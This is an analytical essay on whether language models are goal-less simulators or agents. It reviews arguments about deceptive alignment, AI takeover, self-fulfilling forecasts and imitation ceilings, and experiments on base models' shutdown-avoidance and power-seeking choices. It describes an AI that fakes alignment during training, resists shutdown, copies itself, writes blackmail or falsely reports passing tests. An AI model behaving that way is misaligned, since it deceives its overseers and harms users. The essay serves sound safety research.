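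Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who thinks of an object keeps the same one throughout the game, but a chatbot only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects that all fit. The network's internal state is the same before each of these replies, so it can't have settled on one object. They note that the chatbot could easily avoid this by recording its choice in a hidden monologue. In the same way, they think of a chatbot as maintaining a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on.

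Regenerating replies also helps tell kinds of falsehood apart. If a chatbot is making things up, its answers vary widely. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, such as someone who thinks France still hold the football World Cup, it keeps giving the same wrong answer. A character who deceives on purpose may be consistent too, but has to adapt the lie to the listener. For example, a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An investigator could play both buyers and compare the answers.

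Shanahan and colleagues didn't examine a network, and they take no position on whether characters are explicitly represented inside one. Their statement that the simulator has no goals therefore doesn't settle whether an agent is playing the roles. The writer Gwern says that people who use GPT for long enough start to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. *Simulators* replies that such an agent should behave in recognisable ways. Given the chance, it would make its future text easier to predict, improve itself as a predictor, and resist being shut down. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that a person told to predict the text of an old manuscript might phone the librarian at Oxford and ask what it says.

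Language models in 2022 didn't do these things, but they had few opportunities to. The stronger argument is that pretraining doesn't reward any of them, so we don't need a role-player to explain how the models behave. This doesn't rule one out, because janus also warns that models may pick up habits that training doesn't reward. But janus calls the role-player an additional hypothesis and reports having seen no evidence for it. Even if a model acquired preferences by accident, janus sees no particular reason to expect them to be about predicting text.

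The distinction between simulator and agent may not matter much to people affected by what a model does. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real harm while playing a character who fears being shut down. They also limit their account to base models and say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after reinforcement learning.

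### Does "simulator" describe the network?

In the comments under *Simulators*, readers disagreed about what calling a model a simulator implies. Charlie Steiner accepts that generating text is a simulation in which the text is the state and the model supplies the rule for moving from one state to the next. He rejects the idea that the network contains a representation of the physical world and runs it forward to predict what someone would write.

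Oliver Habryka objects that the modest reading has almost no content. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also steps a game forward move by move, and calling it a "simulator" explains little about it. Steiner answers that AlphaZero can't take over a game from Magnus Carlsen and continue in Carlsen's style, because its training favoured good moves over typical ones. That seems right to me as far as behaviour goes, and the two kinds of training do differ in this way.

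Habryka's stronger objection is to the ambitious reading. Actors playing a historical figure think about the period, notice which scenes will be hard to perform, and sometimes solve a problem with their own knowledge, then present the solution as one the character might have found. A network could likewise predict a person's text through a process nothing like that person's thinking.

Rohin Shah defends "simulator" as a rule of thumb for predicting what a base model will write. The rule is to work out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far, then ask what that process would write next. This sometimes fails. For example, a document that lists large numbers with their prime factors probably came from someone who started with the primes and multiplied them, but a model can't continue it correctly without doing the factoring. Joe Collman prefers to say that GPT currently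 produces simulations, because saying it "is a simulator" implies that we know more about the network than we do.

Some research on the internals of language models fits Andreas's claim that models infer the source of what they read. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, found components in a transformer's activations that grow and shrink with the evidence in the context. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* reports that language models encode the mixture of topics behind a text. But a network can track who is probably writing without simulating anything like that person's mind.

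*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that the task that shaped a system doesn't tell us what its thoughts are like. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a maths problem is thinking about maths, and a monk can choose celibacy. Anthropic researchers found that Claude predicts line breaks using a mechanism nobody could have deduced from the loss: it represents its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves.

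Alexander argues against the claim that AI is "just" a next-token predictor and so can't really think. His reasoning also weakens the claim that a model is just a simulator and so can't have goals, which is close to a claim in his earlier essay. But his analogy doesn't show that predictors do have goals, because pretraining, unlike evolution, doesn't select by the results of actions. Whether goals could arise some other way needs a separate argument.

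### What the text leaves out

Bob's answer to his nephew depended on more than the words before it. He may have been joking, or have known the right figure and disliked it. Corielli (2026) argues in *The Need for an External Observer* that human writing depends on facts, intentions and circumstances that the text often doesn't contain, so even a perfect next-token predictor learns only an average over them.

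Corielli demonstrates this with strings of 0s and 1s from a source that has two hidden modes. In one mode the digits strictly alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin toss. Suppose the digits so far have alternated, and that the ideal predictor therefore gives the alternating mode a probability of 90%. It then gives the next alternation a probability of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

If the source is in coin-toss mode, the true probability is 50%, so the prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits when the real uncertainty is 1 bit. A bigger network wouldn't help, because 95% is the correct prediction given only the digits. Raising the temperature wouldn't help either, because it would add errors whenever the source was alternating.

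Outside information can help if it is reliable enough and the model has learned what it means. Suppose a signal identifies the hidden mode correctly with probability γ, and it indicates coin tosses. Coin tosses then become the more likely mode only if γ is above 0.9, the probability the predictor had given to the wrong mode. With γ at 0.95, the probability of an alternation drops from 95% to 66%, which is still too high.

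The predictor is calibrated here, because the digits do alternate in 95% of the cases that look like this one. The example shows only that a predictor can match the text without knowing the situation behind it, and janus lists this gap among the questions that *Simulators* leaves open.

### When a predictor acts on its own predictions

The missing information causes a further problem when a model's outputs become actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

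The model predicts the records correctly. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once it sees which box the expert chose, it predicts the prize with certainty, because in the records the prize always follows. If the model instead chooses a box by sampling from its own predictions, it picks each box half the time and still predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%. The error arises because the model treats its own random choice as if it were made by someone who knew where the prize was.

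In symbols, let θ be the location of the prize and a the box opened:

- After the expert's choice: P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1
- After the model's own choice: P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2

The "do" marks an action that the chooser took without knowing θ, so the action carries no information about θ. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. Unlike the compounding errors discussed earlier, it affects even a model that predicts the records perfectly.

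Something similar could happen to a model working as a programmer. People usually write "I ran the tests and they all passed" after running the tests, so if a model samples that sentence without having run anything, the natural continuation is a report of working code. This would be fine in a story, where nothing outside the text determines whether the tests passed. With real code, the same habit of staying consistent with earlier text can lead the model to false beliefs.

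The delusion disappears if the model has the information the expert had, for example because the prompt includes the prize's location. It matters less when the model's observations are informative enough to reveal the hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues show that otherwise the model has to treat its own actions as interventions, which it can learn to do if training compares its choices with what the expert would have done in its place. Ordinary pretraining provides no such comparison, because the documents contain only other people's actions.

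## Could a pure predictor still come to pursue goals?

Pretraining gives a model no reason to steer events, as janus argued, but a network might still acquire goals that training didn't reward. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a predictor of human behaviour is very unlikely to wipe out humanity in pursuit of such goals. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be imitating humans very badly, which an advanced imitator presumably wouldn't do. The argument applies to any system that learns to predict what a person would do next, including a language model trained on human text.

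This claim is narrow, since an imitator could still lie, steal or sabotage because people do. A million copies of one ordinary person, working day and night, could also have effects that no ordinary person has had.

An earlier theorem gives the idea a formal basis. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) shows that if an event would be unlikely with the human demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit. But unlike a language model in pretraining, the paper's imitator can ask the demonstrator what to do, which it does less and less often as it learns.

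Most of the 2025 paper responds to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In most of these arguments, some part of the network takes control of the output to pursue its own goals.

### A subroutine that directs attention

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the oldest of these arguments in 2008. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, it runs:

1. An imitator predicts what a human would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
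3. Whatever makes those decisions must have a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to take control of humanity first, if possible, and use every available resource.
5. The part of the network that directs attention will realise this and do it.

Cohen and Hutter dispute the last two steps. They argue that an accurate next prediction is a short-term goal and that conquering the world is a slow way to reach it. Their main reply concerns what this part of the network, which they call a subagent, would believe about its own actions. The simplest belief that fits its experience is that its actions affect only the computation inside the predictor. All its past actions have changed which computations run there, and none had a visible effect on the outside world before the prediction came out. Anything that happens afterwards is irrelevant to its goal.

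To predict people, the network needs a detailed picture of the Earth, and the Earth contains the computer that runs the network. Cohen and Hutter argue that the subagent still couldn't work out its influence from this picture, because the picture includes, at most, the actions the subagent really takes. To choose between actions, the subagent must also know what would follow from the ones it doesn't take, which requires a rule connecting each possible action to a change in one particular computer. The laws of physics don't supply that rule, so the subagent would need a more complicated model that has never helped it predict anything.

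This reply would work just as well for a weather predictor, since it doesn't depend on predicting people. It assumes that the subagent's world ends when the prediction comes out, which is true in pretraining. In a chat, however, the model's earlier words come back as input along with the user's reactions, so the subagent would get new evidence that its output affects the outside world. Pretraining would not have given it a reason to use that evidence, though.

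### Optimal behaviour as the simplest explanation

David Krueger's argument, from 2019, starts from the preference that learning systems have for simple explanations:

1. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. An imitator will probably find some human actions that are most simply described as optimal ways to achieve X.
3. In similar situations, it will therefore pursue X optimally instead of humanly.
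4. The optimal way to pursue X typically involves taking control of humanity.

The first two steps are somewhat plausible. Correct addition is a much simpler rule than addition with a tired clerk's mistakes, and a network trained on many correct sums may well learn the simpler rule.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all of its data, not only the sums. A theory that people act like perfect optimisers in certain contexts and like ordinary people nearly everywhere else would be cumbersome. And if optimal behaviour includes taking over the world to be sure of success, no human has ever behaved optimally, even in making ever smaller computer chips. They think the argument relies on two different ideas of competence, because the data fit ordinary good work but the conclusion requires limitless ambition.

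A messy network might still settle on a wrong explanation that is close to the right one. Cohen and Hutter expect training to correct this, because an advanced algorithm will likely make any small change that improves predictions. That seems too confident, since gradient descent never found the planning solution to the path-star puzzle, even though that solution had a lower loss. Training also can't distinguish between explanations that differ only in situations missing from the data. These are reasons to expect odd errors in unfamiliar situations, but most such errors have nothing to do with taking control of anything.

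### Deceptive alignment

A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the idea of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system behaves as its developers want during training only because it expects this to serve some other goal later. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for an imitator:

1. One network that would fit the data works out what a person might do in each context and gives matching probabilities.
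2. A different network could fit the data equally well. It contains a subagent that has a goal of its own and controls the output.
3. The subagent believes that it is part of a program on a computer on Earth, that training will change its parameters to make human behaviour more probable, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
4. These beliefs are true and subagents are a natural thing for training to produce, so the second network might emerge.
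5. During training, the subagent predicts accurately so that its parameters will stay as they are.
6. After training, it chooses outputs that help it take control.

They first point out that the 2019 paper takes its examples from reinforcement learning and says only that deception could happen. Evidence about reinforcement learning doesn't automatically apply to next-token prediction.

Their first objection is to the beliefs. A subagent would exist only because it helped the network predict, and it can do that without assuming that the world continues after the next weight update or having a view about which part of the world counts as "itself". Cohen and Hutter go further and say that an imitator lacks the information from which these beliefs would follow. That is doubtful for language models, whose training text includes detailed explanations of how developers train and deploy language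 models, as well as discussions of deceptive alignment. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because a network can have this information about language models in general without using it to choose its outputs, and next-token prediction doesn't reward it for starting to do so.

The second objection is that gradient descent should remove the deceptive subagent. To predict well, a deceptive network must contain some part that computes what a human would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's answer, and Cohen and Hutter remark that a rock could do the same. Training should therefore replace the subagent with a constant "yes" and use its parameters to improve the predictions. The subagent can't prevent this because it can essentially only approve or not, which gives it no way to cancel a gradient that has a separate value for every parameter.

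This may exaggerate how quickly the subagent would disappear. Suppose its approval acts as a gate with the value 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is how strongly it approves. The gate's slope is 0.25 when z is 0 but only about 0.00005 when z is 10, so a subagent that always approves firmly would get almost no gradient through the gate. Weight decay and useful computations competing for the same parameters would still weaken it, but perhaps slowly. Cohen and Hutter don't consider their argument conclusive, partly because some network designs reuse the same weights for several purposes.

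### When the author isn't human

Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting its data so that they can later insert a well-timed false prediction. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to pick our world out of many, and that it is simpler to suppose the data came directly from such a world, without the beings. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person making plans contains the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan in a computer's memory does nothing until something carries it out.

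The last argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model infers that its recent text is part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues that story. Cohen and Hutter think a model would infer this only if the prompt set up such a story. It would then write what a human author would write, and the scheme would fail even if someone connected the model to the internet, because human authors don't know how to take over the real world.

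That reply, the basic argument and most of the answer to Krueger depend on the author being human, but the replies about the subagent's beliefs and its gradients do not.

A prompt that leads the model to predict a fictional AI is the milder problem. Human authors write most AI villains, so a villain's plan will usually be no better than what a novelist could devise. Such a plan can still do harm if the model has access to email, since a thriller writer has enough skill to write a blackmail threat.

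Suppose the prompt is the first page of a strategy paper dated 2045, written by the most capable AI system in the world. No training document has that author, so the loss doesn't determine what the model should predict. The model might write what a person pretending to be such a system would write, in which case the reply to Branwen still works. Or it might extrapolate from weaker authors to stronger ones, as it has learned to do within the human range. Human ability would then no longer limit the plan, and the model would also have to guess what such an author would want. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a potentially fatal danger of predictors, because a model that starts predicting other AI systems instead of humans may be predicting malign ones.

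The assumption that people wrote the data is also becoming less true. Cohen and Hutter ask why a model would prefer "a story about a superintelligence" to "humans on Earth" as an explanation of its text, when the second is the truth. But language models now write some of the text on the web, and many of them have been through reinforcement learning, to which Cohen and Hutter don't extend their reassurance. (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that even keeping such a model close to a purely predictive one doesn't reliably restrain it.)

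### Goals in the text instead of the network

A predictor with no aims can also generate a character or a program that has them. In Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a developer builds a text predictor that has no wants, remembers nothing between uses, and can think for only the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time. The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests an online shop. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to implement each one, and runs all the code.

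The developer reads the program and decides not to run it. The essay then imagines what might have happened if the developer had run it. One copy of the model writes code to coordinate the program's parts, which were working together badly. Other copies add error handling and spread to more computers. One branch starts keeping a database of results, becomes far better organised than the rest, and shuts them down. The underlying model is no smarter than before, and the goal exists only in the programs and in the prompts they keep sending back to it.

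In this story, the program carries out the plans, which is the step Cohen and Hutter found missing from Yudkowsky's argument. People now let coding assistants run the commands the model writes, so this step is often in place before the model has written anything.

But Veedrac's model isn't quite a pure predictor, because its makers have tuned it to give smart and helpful answers. A base model has no general tendency to give better answers, and it would write the paperclip program only if the prompt made that a likely continuation. A commenter on the essay also rejects the suggestion that agency is independent of the power to optimise. Even if that objection is right, a predictor that can write working code can write the first piece of an agent, and nothing in pretraining would discourage it.

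Fiction gives a model many such characters to draw on. In a 2026 essay on the characters that language models play, Anthropic reports that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example of a misaligned goal in stories about AI. A model that has just learned to write as an AI relies on descriptions of AIs in its training text.

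### Forecasts that change the outcome

A predictor could also come to pursue goals because of how its predictions are scored. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run. A false rumour that the bank is failing leads customers to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail.

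In Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a company builds a machine that forecasts whatever its users ask about and learns by reducing its errors. People at the company argue over whether it will come to favour forecasts that make themselves true, even though nobody has told it to manipulate anyone. The worry is that people who act on a forecast can make it more accurate, so training could reinforce forecasts that have this effect.

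Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month if its customers stay calm and a 60% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. They all read a trusted AI system's forecast, and they rush if the forecast chance of failure is above 20%.

| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.25 |
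| 60% | 60% | 0.97 |

Only the forecasts of 2% and 60% are stable, meaning that they are still correct after everyone has heard them. The expected loss at a stable forecast equals the entropy of the outcome, which is 0.14 bits at 2% and 0.97 bits at 60%. If training rewarded the system for how accurate its announced forecasts turned out to be, it would learn to announce 2%.

The customers would be happy with that, but the system would be favouring certainty, not the survival of banks. If a rush of withdrawals made failure 99% likely, announcing 99% would have an expected loss of only 0.08 bits, so the system would do best by making that announcement and ruining the bank.

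It might not even give a stable forecast. Suppose the chance of failure is 15% plus half of whatever the system announces. The only stable forecast is 30%, with an expected loss of 0.88 bits. If the system announces 10%, the true chance is 20%, so the forecast is wrong, but the expected loss is only 0.79 bits. A formula for the slope of the expected loss shows why. If p is the announced probability, f the actual probability that results, and f′ the rate at which f changes with p, the slope (in natural-log units) is

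(p − f) / (p(1 − p)) + f′ · ln((1 − p)/p)

The first term is zero when the forecast is correct. The second is the gain or loss from influencing the outcome, and it is zero only if the forecast has no influence or is exactly 50%.

This doesn't contradict the proof that log loss rewards the true probabilities, because that proof treats the true probabilities as fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper that states it explicitly. Other proper scoring rules have the same problem. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that they can fail to deter an expert from manipulating events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule sometimes makes a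 false forecast optimal, and that under fairly mild assumptions the optimal forecast is almost never the stable one. It also shows how to design rules for yes-or-no questions that bring the two as close together as desired, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. It shows that no rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

In pretraining, the text is already written, so predictions can't change it and f′ is zero. This makes the second term of the formula zero, which removes the incentive to influence anything.

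### When model text becomes training text

Developers train each new model on an updated corpus that includes earlier models' writing and records of what people did after reading it, so one model's predictions can shape the next model's training data.

In the bank example, suppose the first model's public forecast is a 10% chance of failure. Customers stay calm, the records show a failure rate of 2%, and a second model trained on those records forecasts 2%. If the first forecast had been 30%, customers would have panicked and later models would have settled on 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeated retraining leads to stable or nearly stable forecasts. But each round of training treats its data as fixed, so nothing would move the models from 60% to 2%, even though the loss would be lower at 2%. Feedback through the data can therefore keep a self-fulfilling forecast in place without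 training any model to prefer a more predictable world.

A different pressure does appear, because text that people copy takes up more of the next corpus. Suppose a chatbot explains a formula unusually clearly. Students repeat the explanation in blog posts and papers, the next model trains on those, and training strengthens whatever computation in the new model produces the same explanation. Like natural selection among genes, this process requires no intent. Over many rounds, it would favour patterns that tend to get repeated, and some of those patterns might change what people believe or do.

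The pressure is probably weak for now, because a full round takes months, other people's writing dilutes the effect, and developers filter what they collect. The pressure would grow if models learned continuously from new text, or if they read web pages that showed the results of their own earlier output.

Traits seem to pass from one generation of models to the next, although the example here, a habit of refusing requests, is far from being a goal. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. It contrasts these base models with LLaMA 1 7B, whose training text predates ChatGPT. Chatbot transcripts on the web are a plausible source of the habit, although people also refuse things in writing.

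Developers could also accidentally create a stronger pressure towards self-fulfilling forecasts. A commenter on *predictors as agents* points out that an algorithm that tries many random settings and keeps the most accurate would favour such forecasts, while gradient descent, which only improves predictions locally, wouldn't necessarily. A company that deployed several models and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often would be running the first kind of search.

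### Tests on base models

Researchers have recently begun to test base models for behaviour that looks goal-directed. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) gave two Qwen3 base models 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and deception. Each scenario ended with a short instruction either to protect the model's ability to finish the task or to be transparent and accept being overridden. Another language model judged the responses. With the first instruction, 66% of the smaller model's usable responses and 60% of the larger model's proposed or endorsed the behaviour. With the second, 24% and 25% did.

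Such a large shift from one short instruction suggests that the prompt sets the character's aims, as a simulator account would predict. The remaining quarter is harder to interpret because, as Hoscilowicz notes, base models follow instructions less reliably than post-trained ones, and without a neutral version of the prompt we can't tell what the models would have done by default.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the training text instead of the prompt. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the training text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would be useful for many different goals, for example because it gained the system resources or kept it running. The scenarios were divided into two sets. The added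 documents, about 1% of the training text, described AI systems in situations like those in the first set but not the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

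Choosing randomly between the two options would give 50%, so the 45% is weak evidence that ordinary pretraining produces a power-seeking character. The drop to 9% is much more informative, especially since a similar drop occurred on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. It shows that how a base model portrays an AI depends largely on its training text. If a fixed drive for power or survival had produced the choices, changing such a small share of that text shouldn't have affected them so much.

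Both experiments asked models to play a part, so they measured the character more than the predictor. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, looked for a preference in text where the model is predicting somebody else. A user writes that a coin toss will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one, and the text stops just before the result. A neutral predictor should assign heads and tails equal probability, while a network with its own preference might assign a higher probability to the side that leads to the task it favours.

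Nguyen used 400 versions of the prompt, varying the order of the tasks and which side of the coin each went with. Base models from three families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed almost no preference, though the largest Qwen model showed a mild one for harmless tasks. Clear preferences appeared only in post-trained models.

An agent that acts through its text would also benefit from knowing which text is its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token while reading different texts. The base version of OLMo-3 32B was about as uncertain reading its own writing as reading other models'. Another base model, Llama-3.1-70B, became more certain as it generated text at a low temperature. But low-temperature sampling favors likely tokens, so the model may have been responding to the text's predictability rather than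 to having written it.

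## Does predicting human text stop rewarding ability at the human level?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which suggests a limit on what the models can learn. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching that text, and a perfect match would be only as good as the text itself. An ability that none of the writers had wouldn't seem to improve the match, so training would not reward it. Similarly, researchers who train systems to copy an expert's choices usually don't aim to surpass the expert, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025).

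Part of this argument is a theorem. Suppose that k chess players are equally likely to have made any given move in the training data, and that player i's moves earn an average score of Rᵢ. A perfect predictor gives each move the average of the players' probabilities. If a program draws moves according to those probabilities, the model's average score is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

which can't be higher than the best player's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this, and then show that a small change in how the program draws moves can get round it.

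The idea of an imitation ceiling combines three separate claims:

- The loss stops rewarding improvement once a model reaches human ability.
- Training stops improving the model at about that point, whatever the loss would reward.
- The model writes no better than people do, even if it could, because a prompt draws out ordinary human text.

The theorem supports only the last claim, and only for a program that samples from the model's unaltered probabilities.

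### Text that is harder to predict than to write

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that the loss doesn't stop rewarding ability at the human level, because predicting text sometimes takes more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "3233, 53, 61". Whoever made the list chose two primes and multiplied them. A model reads the product first, so it has to factor 3233 to predict the rest.

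Multiplying primes stays easy as they get longer, but the computation needed to factor their product grows quickly. If each prime has 100 digits, a model that can't factor the product has to spread its probability over about ten options for most digits of the first prime. Its loss is about 3.3 bits per digit, or more than 300 bits in total. A model that could factor the product would lose at most one bit, because it wouldn't know which prime came first.

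Yudkowsky's second example uses hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write a list of codes followed by the original texts, but predicting the texts from their codes would require breaking the hash function.

Ordinary documents can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model that predicts their results section has to work out what happened from the description of the method. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors record that bat farmers with a new disease arrive with a cough and later develop a fever. The doctors can write this down without understanding the disease, but a model that predicts the fever from the earlier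 notes needs something like a theory of the disease.

Even mistakes can be hard to predict. If a pupil writes that 7 × 8 is 54, predicting that answer well requires knowing which errors this pupil tends to make, which is a different skill from making them. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who correctly guesses her character's errors without being as error-prone as the character.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He argued that people's words come from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a model that predicts the words well enough must have learned about those too.

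These examples refute the claim that the loss stops rewarding ability at the human level. Some of the loss comes from the entropy of the text and would remain however capable the model became, but there is no reason a model should reach that minimum just as it becomes as capable as a person. Jan Kulveit, who wrote the most detailed criticism of Yudkowsky's essay, agrees with this conclusion but objects to the reasoning around it.

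### An incentive is not an ability

Kulveit's main objection is that a reward for doing something is little evidence that a system will learn to do it. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but they can't. Yudkowsky imagines someone making up nonsense words, and a mind perceptive enough to give a 20% probability that the next one is "mongo". Kulveit replies that a system with limited computation would learn to recognise random-looking text, use little computation on it, and move on to something more predictable.

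Paul Christiano gives the example of a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the other's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game harder in one sense than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can still win a third of the time by choosing at random, which takes no skill. Christiano thinks that language models are likewise so far from a perfect loss that we can learn little about them from how hard it would be to reach.

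Yudkowsky also writes that the models' task is "harder than being an actual human", which Kulveit calls a type error. Human brains also constantly predict sensory input, and predicting every signal from the retina would be as unlimited a task as predicting the internet. We could compare the two tasks only by specifying how well each must be done, and even then the result might not mean much. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which a person can't do, but that doesn't make the phone more intelligent. In a reply on the page of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky says he meant only that human ability isn't enough to do the models' task well. That is correct, but weaker than what many readers took the original wording to mean. A later reviewer on the same page accuses Yudkowsky of making a bold claim but defending a modest one.

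Hard tokens may also be too rare to drive learning. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* contrasts them with a "sea of easier sequences" and suspects that a model would memorise the hard ones instead of learning to work them out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one token in a hundred million requires factoring, and that being able to factor would lower a model's loss by 3 bits on each. Its average loss would fall by 0.00000003 bits. Slightly better placement of commas, saving 0.001 bits on one token in twenty, would lower the average by 0.00005 bits, over 1,600 times as much.

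A model can also get better at predicting commas gradually, while a factoring method that almost works doesn't lower the loss. Gradient descent failed on the path-star puzzle for a similar reason. So the examples that prove most clearly that the loss rewards ability beyond the human level are poor guides to what training will produce. The doctors' case histories are a better guide, because even a partial understanding of disease improves prediction, and the same knowledge helps with many other documents.

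The loss also weights tokens differently than people do. When a model completes "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care whether it predicts "Kenya". The commenter Ward A points out that the loss counts that token no more than "rainy" or "capital". A model can therefore improve for a long time at things that no exam tests.

Christiano also asks whether a model does its most useful thinking when working out what people would write, or by writing out the reasoning a person would. The loss can't settle this. Suppose a user wants to know how a news story will end. The model could predict the ending directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the ending. If the written reasoning gives better answers, much of the model's useful ability comes from repeating steps it learned from people. Christiano thought in 2023 that imitating human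 reasoning was the best way to use models for most valuable work. He also expected models to transform the economy well before they could predict well enough to make such imitation unnecessary.

A model that relies on human reasoning steps may still go beyond human results, since it can take more steps or combine steps from different fields. But it would think more like the people who wrote its training text than Yudkowsky's examples suggest.

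### Small models predict text better than people

If "human level" means a person's skill at predicting text, models passed it years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people played Shannon's guessing game with web text, guessing tokens instead of letters. The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average. GPT-3 got 56% right, and GPT-Neo-125M, with about a thousandth as many parameters, did better than every player.

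Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their scores were between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap came from the strange way models divide up text. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. (That filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do.)

The models learn to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to choose the most likely one, so a second game tested people's probabilities. Nobody can assign a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw two candidates, one from the real text and one generated by a small GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated from 1,640 such comparisons that people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This estimate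 is much less certain than the guessing result because it rests on only 120 passages, participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, and people are bad at expressing uncertainty in numbers.

The experiments show that the loss kept rewarding improvement beyond human skill at prediction, since GPT-Neo-125M beat every player and GPT-3 did better still. They don't show that small models were more capable than people in general, since GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than its human opponents could. A predictor has to estimate the probability of every possible continuation, including details that don't affect quality, while a writer needs only one good continuation. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, a model may also win by storing more facts than a person can, and it could still be poor at planning.

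### How a model can beat every author

A model can also write better than its authors without any ability that they lacked. Suppose that in some chess position each player in the data chooses the best move 40% of the time, and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly plays no better than the players if a program samples from it at a temperature of 1. As described earlier, a lower temperature sharpens the probabilities:

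| Temperature | Best move | Each of the six worse moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At zero temperature, the program always picks the most likely move, so the model always plays the best one. Its probabilities still accurately forecast what the players would do. In effect, the program takes a vote among the players, and the best move gets the most votes because their mistakes are spread over six moves.

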